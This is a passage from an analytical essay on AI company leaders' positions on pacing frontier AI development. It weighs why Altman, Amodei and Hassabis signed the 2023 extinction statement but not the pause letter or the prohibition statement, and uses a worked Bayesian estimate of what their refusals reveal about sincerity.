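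Anthropic's six-week delay partly meets that challenge, as do some features of the proposed law. The law would exempt companies well behind the frontier, the ones costly rules usually hurt most. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free in most areas to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits. A lab trying to write rules for its own benefit would normally want the opposite on both points.

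Sacks's suspicion is more plausible when applied to the ranking among the leading developers. In September Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If they all slow down at the same rate, the leading company keeps its lead. A better test of Anthropic's motives would be whether it still supported the rule when the waiting period applied to its newest model and a rival was catching up.

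The delay appears to have cost Anthropic little so far. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the second essay, according to Parekh. This suggests that investors did not expect the delay to do serious damage, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

### Who should set the pace

Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse but denied that the industry could restrain itself. Karpf noted that Amodei had not been worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf also rejected the comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, arguing that banks listen to supervisors because serious government penalties back them up.

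That was a fair criticism of the September essay, whose only firm commitment was to give evaluators access. The November proposals largely reflect it, since they would give testers the legal power to block training and releases. Until Congress passes such a law, an evaluator who finds a problem at Anthropic can report it but cannot make the company act.

Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would move the decision from labs and national governments to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity. This would come closer than Amodei's law to the public buy-in that the prohibition statement requires. The assembly would still need governments to carry out its decisions, including governments that disliked them.

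### Whether pacing is slow enough

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks Amodei's plan leaves far too little time. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, Lifland would have American labs resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

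Amodei's plan also includes talks with China, and he welcomed White House steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. But he would keep developing AI during the talks. Under Lifland's order, a halt during six months of negotiations would use up a six-month lead. Which order is better depends mostly on how long it will take to learn to align very capable AI. If a year or two would be enough, as Amodei suggests, pacing combined with export controls might provide that time. If it takes a decade, no plausible American lead would last long enough, and the agreement with China would matter more than anything the labs do alone.

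The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports much of the proposed law but objects to the assumption behind it, that competent work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. He thinks Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. The assumption may hold for today's systems but not for superintelligence.

Mowshowitz also doubts Amodei's "Race to the Top", the idea that Anthropic improves the industry by competing successfully and setting an example on safety. In the November essay Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and that the strategy also works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not the leader. If so, Anthropic could give up more than six weeks of its lead and keep some of its influence over other labs. Amodei's argument for staying at the frontier depends on how much influence it would lose, which he has not quantified.

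## Signing the extinction statement but not the calls to stop

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the extinction statement in May 2023 but neither the pause letter nor the prohibition statement. These positions are consistent if the three men believe that a halt would fail to reduce the danger or would sacrifice too much, though believing that AI could kill everyone seems a strong reason to want it stopped. But someone who rejects a halt on those grounds and still calls the danger a global priority should support some other way of reducing it, and Altman's record on that is weaker than Amodei's or Hassabis's.

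### Why the statement was one sentence long

David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, had the idea for a one-sentence statement. He told Canada's Parliament that human extinction had long been taboo in AI research and that researchers feared raising it would hurt their careers. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety kept the text short to unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks or how to prevent them. Hendrycks thought "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would dilute the message. He called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private.

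Hendrycks told Fortune that people might object to small details in a longer text, and that he hoped the sentence would prompt more thought about policy. He also argued that useful policy discussions required people to acknowledge the stakes first, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’ on par with nukes, tech leaders say* (2023). So he left out remedies on purpose, and signing the statement is not evidence that someone supported or opposed a pause. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter in 2025 that its statement was meant to establish a consensus about risks, while the pause letter called for a specific policy on a clear time frame.

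Hassabis has given the fullest account of why he signed. He told his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, that he "thought long and hard" about signing and would have liked an extra sentence in the statement on the benefits of AI. The user williamkiely quotes the passage on LessWrong. Hassabis wanted credible people to oppose the idea that there was no risk at all, which he associated with Yann LeCun of Meta. If anyone cited LeCun as a reason not to discuss safety, Hassabis wanted to be able to answer that he, Hinton, Bengio and Amodei disagreed.

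Hassabis had given a similar explanation in July 2023, when Patel (2023), in *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*, asked how he could sign such a warning while competing to build AI. He called it "a creative tension" and said the warning did not concern existing technology "or even the next few years". He said researchers should use the time before then, perhaps five or ten years, to develop tests for dangerous abilities. On that timetable, he could support the extinction statement and still see no need to stop the next model after GPT-4.

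Altman also distinguished current models from later ones. In June 2023 he said GPT-4 did not pose an existential threat, but asked how sure anyone could be about "GPT-9". He said even a small chance of something really bad "deserves attention", according to Fast Company's *Sam Altman*. On a podcast that October, Amodei said that he had some sympathy for people who found AI frightening, but that a pause didn't make much sense to him.

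Critics objected to the focus on extinction. The linguist Emily Bender wanted people to worry about the harm companies were already doing in the name of AI. Tim Wu, a former White House adviser, thought comparing AI to nuclear weapons drew attention away from this harm.

### The charge of inconsistency

The charge can be set out as an argument with three premises:

1. Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
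2. A global priority warrants measures that reduce the risk at an acceptable cost.
3. A pause or a prohibition is such a measure.
4. Therefore, anyone who signed the extinction statement should support a pause or a prohibition.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a signatory who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. The three executives endorsed the first premise in writing. The second is hard to deny, because there is little point in calling something a priority if it doesn't justify any action. That leaves the third, which is not in the extinction statement. Similarly, two people can both consider preventing nuclear war a global priority, although one wants disarmament and the other thinks deterrence keeps the peace.

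For the reasons given earlier, Amodei and Hassabis denied that a pause in 2023 would have reduced the risk. Altman also argued that stopping would mean giving up benefits he called "tremendous", including better medical care and education. "I think it'd be good to end poverty," he said, adding that he personally did not want to stop a technology that could do that.

Altman's appeal to benefits is a weak objection to the pause letter but a serious one to the prohibition statement, which has no time limit. As a rough calculation, suppose AI would bring equal benefits every year for a century. A six-month pause would lose 0.5% of them, while extinction would lose them all. Counting only these benefits, the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than half a percentage point. The true threshold is lower, since people would lose far more in an extinction than the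 benefits of AI. An executive who rejects the pause because of the lost benefits must therefore think it would barely reduce the risk. A 20-year prohibition would lose 20% of the benefits, so by the same calculation it would have to lower the probability of extinction by more than 20 percentage points.

### What the executives supported instead

The executives who reject the third premise still accept that the risk warrants action, so they should support another measure that they think would work better. They should also change their minds about a halt if their objection to it no longer applies. Amodei did this to some extent. He thought the models of 2023 were too weak to study, and he called for a slower pace once he considered later models worth studying.

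| Executive | Remedy supported in 2023 | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | Licences for the most capable models, outside audits and an international agency | Opposed required government approval in 2025; endorsed pacing in 2026 |
| Amodei | Anthropic's promise to stop if its safeguards fell behind | Proposed a law in 2026 under which testers could block training and releases |
| Hassabis | Research on testing, and international rules | Proposed a US-led testing body in 2026 |

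Hassabis's proposal would eventually require his own company's models to pass the tests too. Axios reported that most of the testing body's board members would be independent, including winners of the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science.

Altman's record is harder to defend. In May 2023 he and two colleagues called for an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. He also supported government licences for developers of the most advanced models. Two years later, according to the Future of Life Institute, he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for US leadership in AI. Since a licence is a form of government approval, this is a larger inconsistency than signing one statement and not another. He may have been objecting to a broader requirement than the one he had proposed, which would have applied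 only above a high threshold of capability.

Altman may also have become less afraid. The institute noted that his 2025 essay on the arrival of superintelligence described it as "impressive but manageable". If he saw less danger, he had less reason to support a prohibition that October. But his name is still on the extinction statement, and OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it treated the risks of superintelligence as "potentially catastrophic" and that studying them could help decide whether the whole field should slow down. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, suggested asking the 2023 signatories to reaffirm the statement. Altman's answer would help show whether he still accepts the first premise.

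### Real disagreement about remedies

The best evidence that the executives simply disagreed about remedies is that people without a lab to protect made the same choice. Mowshowitz signed the extinction statement but not the pause letter, which he considered "deeply flawed". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, did the same, but he is a less clear example because in March 2023 he still worked at Google and was avoiding criticism of AI companies.

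Both men later signed the 2025 prohibition statement, so their example does less to explain why the executives did not sign it. It does show that someone who feared extinction could reasonably decline to sign the pause letter.

Amodei has also signed the July 2026 petition on pacing, which concerned remedies he agreed with. Fortune (2026) reported that several of Anthropic's co-founders signed it too. This is evidence that he is willing to sign statements that make requests, though this request was to the US government and not to Anthropic.

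Altman's stated reasons in 2023 did not depend on China. He said people asserted as fact that cooperation with China was impossible, but he suspected they were wrong. He thought global regulation could make AI safe and was a much better option than stopping it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says AI Could End Poverty*. Someone who thinks regulation will work can coherently sign the extinction statement and oppose a pause. But Altman's opposition to government approval in 2025 makes it harder to explain all his refusals this way.

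### The low cost of the extinction statement

A simpler explanation is that the executives signed the extinction statement because it was the only one of the texts that required nothing of them. The writer Daniel Jeffries took this view in InformationWeek's *Tech Leaders Endorse AI 'Extinction' Bombshell Statement*: "Looks good. Costs nothing." Fortune's David Meyer thought the statement's lack of detail was "no doubt a big draw" for AI leaders such as Altman, because it left their options open.

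The pattern of signatures fits this explanation and real disagreement about remedies equally well. The absence of other executives is more informative. Sundar Pichai and Satya Nadella led the two most powerful companies in the field and did not sign, although signing would not have committed them to anything either. If signing had no drawbacks and made an executive look good, they would probably have signed. Either they disagreed with the statement, or they saw a drawback to signing it.

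A chief executive who links the company's technology to extinction may invite stricter regulation and give future plaintiffs a statement to quote against the company. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called the extinction statement "without precedent" and asked when technology entrepreneurs had ever told the public that their own work could wipe out the human race, according to IT Brew (2023). Even so, signing it was a far smaller sacrifice than halting a training run would have been.

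### Public relations and regulatory capture

Other critics thought the warning was good for business. The technology columnist Brian Merchant had already argued in March 2023 that "apocalyptic doomsaying" served as marketing for someone in Altman's position. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz speculated that the campaign might be linked to the executives' calls for regulation. The Los Angeles Times article *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) reported both views and compared the executives' calls with those of social media companies, which had asked for regulation and then helped write the rules. Sceptics also suspected that talk of distant dangers would help companies avoid rules on present ones.

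Altman's conduct gives this explanation some support. Around the time he was calling for regulation in general, he threatened to withdraw OpenAI from Europe because he thought the EU's planned AI law went too far. He then partly retracted the threat, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). A company that wanted to look responsible while avoiding strict rules might behave this way, but so might one that sincerely wanted different rules.

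Altman called the charge of regulatory capture "transparently, intellectually dishonest". He said small start-ups and open-source models below a very high capability threshold should not face much regulation. This answers the concern about small companies, but not the concern about new competitors at the frontier, which would still need approval.

The main problem with the marketing explanation is that Altman and Hassabis were worried about AI before either had a chatbot to sell. Altman published an essay in 2015 on why people should fear machine intelligence, and said the same year that AI would "most likely" lead to the end of the world. Hassabis met Shane Legg, with whom he later co-founded DeepMind, at a lecture on AI safety. In addition, many of the statement's signatories were professors with no AI company to promote.

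The executives could well have had mixed motives, since a person can fear extinction and also prefer rules that would burden competitors. Altman's 2025 testimony is the hardest evidence to fit with regulatory capture, because someone who wanted licences to protect OpenAI from competition had little reason to tell Congress that government approval would be a disaster.

### Belief that one's own lab is safer

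An executive may also fear AI in general but trust their own company to build it. This belief has long been part of the industry. According to williamkiely, Musk helped found OpenAI after Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told him that Hassabis could not be trusted with artificial general intelligence. In a 2018 email to Musk, Brockman contrasted the work OpenAI should do on safety with the "fig leaf" at other institutions, and wrote that OpenAI should not be willing to destroy the world in a close race.

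Hassabis told Patel that he was "incredibly competitive" and that his researchers wanted both to be first and to do the work responsibly. Amodei's "Race to the Top" likewise depends on Anthropic setting a better example than its rivals.

This belief is a good reason not to stop alone, because less careful labs would then take the lead. Whether it is also a reason to reject a joint pause depends on which lab is ahead, so it explains Altman's position better than Amodei's. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have held back OpenAI while weaker labs caught up, which gave Altman a reason to oppose it if he thought OpenAI was the safest lab. Amodei's lab was behind, so if he thought Anthropic was safer than OpenAI, a pause that narrowed the gap should have appealed to him.

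Outsiders should also be cautious about such claims because, if each of the three executives believed his own lab was the safest, at least two would be wrong.

### How much a refusal reveals

Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives a way to estimate what a refusal reveals about an executive's sincerity. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that an executive sincerely fears extinction and that he does not. Suppose also that a sincere executive would decline to sign a call to stop with probability 0.7, and an insincere one with probability 0.95. These numbers are illustrative. The probability that an executive who declined is sincere is then:

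(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.35 / 0.825 ≈ 0.42

The refusal lowers the estimate from 50% to about 42%, which is a small change. Declining is weak evidence because both kinds of executive would usually do it. The result depends mainly on how often a sincere executive would decline:

| Chance that a sincere executive declines | Chance that an executive who declined is sincere |
|---|---|
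| 90% | 49% |
| 70% | 42% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 30% | 24% |

The other assumption matters much less. If the chance that an insincere executive declines were 85% instead of 95%, the result would rise only from 42% to 45%.

A sincere executive had several good reasons not to sign the pause letter, and Mowshowitz's refusal suggests that they could persuade someone without a company to protect. The prohibition statement left out the fixed six months and the immediate halt, and both he and Hinton signed it. A refusal in 2025 is therefore probably stronger evidence of insincerity than one in 2023. If half of sincere executives would have declined in 2025, the estimated chance that an executive who declined was sincere falls to 34%.

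A single belief, such as that rivals would never stop, could explain why an executive declined both calls. The second refusal would then add less information than the first, so an outsider should not simply apply the calculation twice.

Signing would have been stronger evidence about an executive's sincerity than not signing. On the original numbers, 30% of sincere executives and 5% of insincere ones would sign, so a signatory has about an 86% chance of being sincere. But insincere executives might sign more often if they expected no halt to follow. If 20% of them signed, that chance would fall to 60%.

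### Whether their professed values require a signature

The LessWrong post *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* argues that Musk, Hassabis and Amodei should sign the prohibition statement. Musk and Hassabis had said they would slow down if they could, and Amodei had wished for more time. The post finds "not much daylight" between such remarks and the statement. It also argues that signing would make it harder for lab heads to dismiss coordination as something that will never happen.

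This argument is stronger than the general charge of inconsistency because it starts from what the executives say they want, which is more time that they cannot take alone. A prohibition would bind their rivals too, and they could call for one without stopping first. The argument became stronger in September 2026, when the executives endorsed pacing. Amodei wrote then that "fully addressing the risks requires even more prudence", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

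A commenter on the post replied that people tend to call someone a hypocrite for urging collective action without acting alone. An executive who signed and kept building would face that accusation, as Musk did after the pause letter. The commenter thought the statement needed to make clear that any commitment applied only if the world coordinated. This is a good reason to improve the wording, but an executive could also sign and publish that condition separately.

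A stronger reply is that wanting more time is different from wanting a prohibition. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. The prohibition would last until there was both scientific consensus and public support, and either condition could keep it in force for decades. A reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both. Labs may especially dislike the requirement for public support. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed the statement, recalled hearing there that the company had to sell the public on artificial general intelligence, or people would not let it be built.

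Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, added that any practical version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". He thought preventing superintelligence everywhere would require a global organisation with essentially unchecked power. An executive who agreed could sincerely want to slow down and still consider the prohibition worse than the risk from superintelligence.

Supporters of the statement had several answers. Mowshowitz replied that a statement endorsing the alternative, building superintelligence soon after it becomes possible, would not be pleasant to sign either. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that a statement of values can come first and detailed plans later. Max Tegmark pointed out that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to implement.

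Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the 2023 extinction statement, which contained no plan, so they cannot consistently reject the prohibition statement only because it lacks details. But the prohibition statement rules out any plan that allows superintelligence before the two conditions are met, while the extinction statement left every remedy open. Someone who favours gradual approval of stronger models, as Amodei does, therefore has a substantive reason not to sign the prohibition statement.

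The executives could still write their own joint statement calling for a slowdown that starts once inspectors can check every frontier lab, with a fixed date for deciding whether to continue. This would address the objections about acting alone and about a ban with no end. An executive who says he wants more time but declined to sign such a statement would need to give a different reason.
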